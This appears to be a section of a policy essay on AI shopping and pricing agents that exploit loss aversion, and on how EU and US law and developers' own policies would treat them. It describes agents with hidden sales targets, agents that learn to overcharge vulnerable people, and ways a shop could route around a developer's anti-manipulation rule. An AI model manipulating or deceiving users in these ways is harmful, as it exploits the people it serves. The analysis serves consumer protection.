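Buyers could also use an agent of their own. A simple one would rewrite each offer in the same plain form before the buyer saw it, with the cover removed from the basket and its price shown next to the chance and cost of a repair. It would leave the decisions to the buyer. The most the buyer would pay for the cover would then fall from about 42.50 to 16.50 or less, even though the buyer is as loss-averse as before.

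An agent that acts for its owner can do some things better than people. It can choose truly at random, so nobody can learn its habits in rock-paper-scissors. In the ultimatum game, it can refuse every offer below 30 without getting angry or getting used to lower ones. But if the other side's agent is just as firmly committed to offering 1, neither side gets anything, like the two aware drivers in Chicken who never swerve.

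The language models that Cherep and colleagues tested were mostly easier to nudge than people, so a delegate may need protection too. It also has to work for the buyer, but a shopping assistant supplied by a platform may favour sellers who pay the platform. A shop might also turn away agents it doesn't control or charge them more. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would cover buyers' agents, among other things. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), it would give consumers clear rights when an AI agent buys for them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it protects people well enough when such agents are involved.

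### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort behaviour, or aim to. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
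4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability if they meet the same requirements of distortion and harm. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loss aversion affects people of every age and income, so an agent that exploits it in everyone probably doesn't breach this part, though one that targets people in debt might. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

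The Commission explained how it reads these bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes that the bans do not require any human to have intended the deception. A shop whose agent learns from profit therefore could not defend itself by showing that nobody told the agent to manipulate people. However, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

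The requirement of significant harm rules out most of the games in the earlier experiments. Overpaying by 28, for example, is hardly significant harm. But Recital 29 of the Act mentions harms that accumulate over time, so an agent that overcharged the same person every day for years might qualify. Sabour and colleagues' assistant with a hidden target would be the clearest match if it steered people's life savings instead of their choice of a fictional fitness tracker.

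An older and more specific rule may apply more easily to the phone cover. Under Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, buyers can reclaim an extra payment if the shop obtained it through a default option they had to reject to avoid paying. They don't have to prove manipulation or harm, but they do have to notice the charge. The directive largely excludes financial services, so the shop might argue that its cover is insurance and falls outside the rule.

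### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for online selling. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban does not require significant harm, so it could apply to a cover in the basket at 40. The proposal also has a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend without a new law. In large cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

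Article 13, the rule on personalised prices, is much narrower. It would apply only if a price based on profiling is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out whether a consumer is either. An agent that learned by trial and error to charge vulnerable people more might fall outside the rule, because nobody at the company would know which customers were vulnerable.

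Critics disagree about the proposal's definition of vulnerability, which includes circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at a digital rights group, is less satisfied, and stresses in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure. A loss-averse buyer on an ordinary day would probably not count as vulnerable under this definition.

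### American rules

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so an overcharge of 28 could count. The shop would argue that buyers could have avoided it by removing the cover. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

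States and cities have focused on personalised prices. A New York law requires sellers to tell customers when they use an algorithm and the customer's personal data to set a price. The law exempts businesses that are subject to insurance law, so the notice might never appear next to an offer of phone insurance.

Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle have also banned the practice, and that New York City's council voted 44 to 5 in November 2026 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and an exception for genuine discounts. The bans vary in scope. New Jersey's applies to groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). A statewide New York bill passed in June, but Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reported on 19 November that business groups were urging the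 governor to veto it, while the attorney general advised against a veto.

Bans on personalised offers suit the ultimatum game. An agent that must make everyone the same offer can't keep its lowest offers for the people who would accept them, so if enough responders would reject a low offer, they also protect those who would accept it.

No ruling on these examples exists to go by, but this is how the rules would probably apply:

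| Case | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | US bans on personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover in the basket at 40 | no, the harm is too small | probably | only if personal data set the price |
| Sales assistant with a hidden target | yes, if the stakes are high | probably | no |
| Lottery ticket for 100,000 with honest odds | doubtful, since nothing is hidden | doubtful | no |
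| Lower offers to people who have accepted them before | doubtful | only for minors and vulnerable people | yes, where the ban covers the product |
| Predicting habits in rock-paper-scissors | no | no | no |

### Developers' own policies

AI companies have their own rules on manipulation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has treated harmful manipulation as a severe risk since September 2025, and the Gemini 3 model card included results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, and it handles persuasion through usage rules and its specification for model behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and companies that use Claude may not have it manipulate users against their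 interests.

Anthropic's rule has no threshold of significant harm, so as written it covers more of the earlier cases than the AI Act does. But it applies only to what Claude does. A shop can avoid it by letting a small pricing program set the basket and the price while the language model only chats, or by training an openly available model with profit as the objective.

### Small losses, ignored notices and blocked corrections

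A rule that applies only above a threshold of significant harm would allow an agent to take 28 from each of a million people, because no one person loses much. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these cases but also many trivial ones, and regulators have limited staff. Banning specific known tricks avoids this problem, but only until an agent finds a new one.

Disclosure is cheaper, but people may ignore it. Buyers can't learn from New York's notice whether their price is higher than other people's or what they could do about it. Disclosure can work when people are able to act on it. Participants in Blonski and colleagues' experiment knew when they faced a profit-maximising algorithm, and in the shorter games they soon stopped trusting it. They also saw the result of every round, whereas someone buying a phone cover may never learn that it was overpriced.

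Off switches have a similar weakness, because they protect only people who change the default, and most don't. The Digital Fairness Act would largely let companies keep addictive features such as autoplay if users can turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, and reports that the Commission rejected having the features off by default, partly out of concern for business models.

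Strict rules can also block correction. Carroll and colleagues' penalty penalises any move away from a user's initial tastes, even one the user would welcome. The refund rule in the Consumer Rights Directive makes no exception for a good deal, so it would discourage the shop from adding the cover at 12 for a buyer who would otherwise forget it. That rule does little harm, though, because the agent could require the buyer to answer yes or no before paying. The forgetful buyer would then get the cover at 12, and a buyer who faced a price of 40 could refuse without giving up anything already in the basket.
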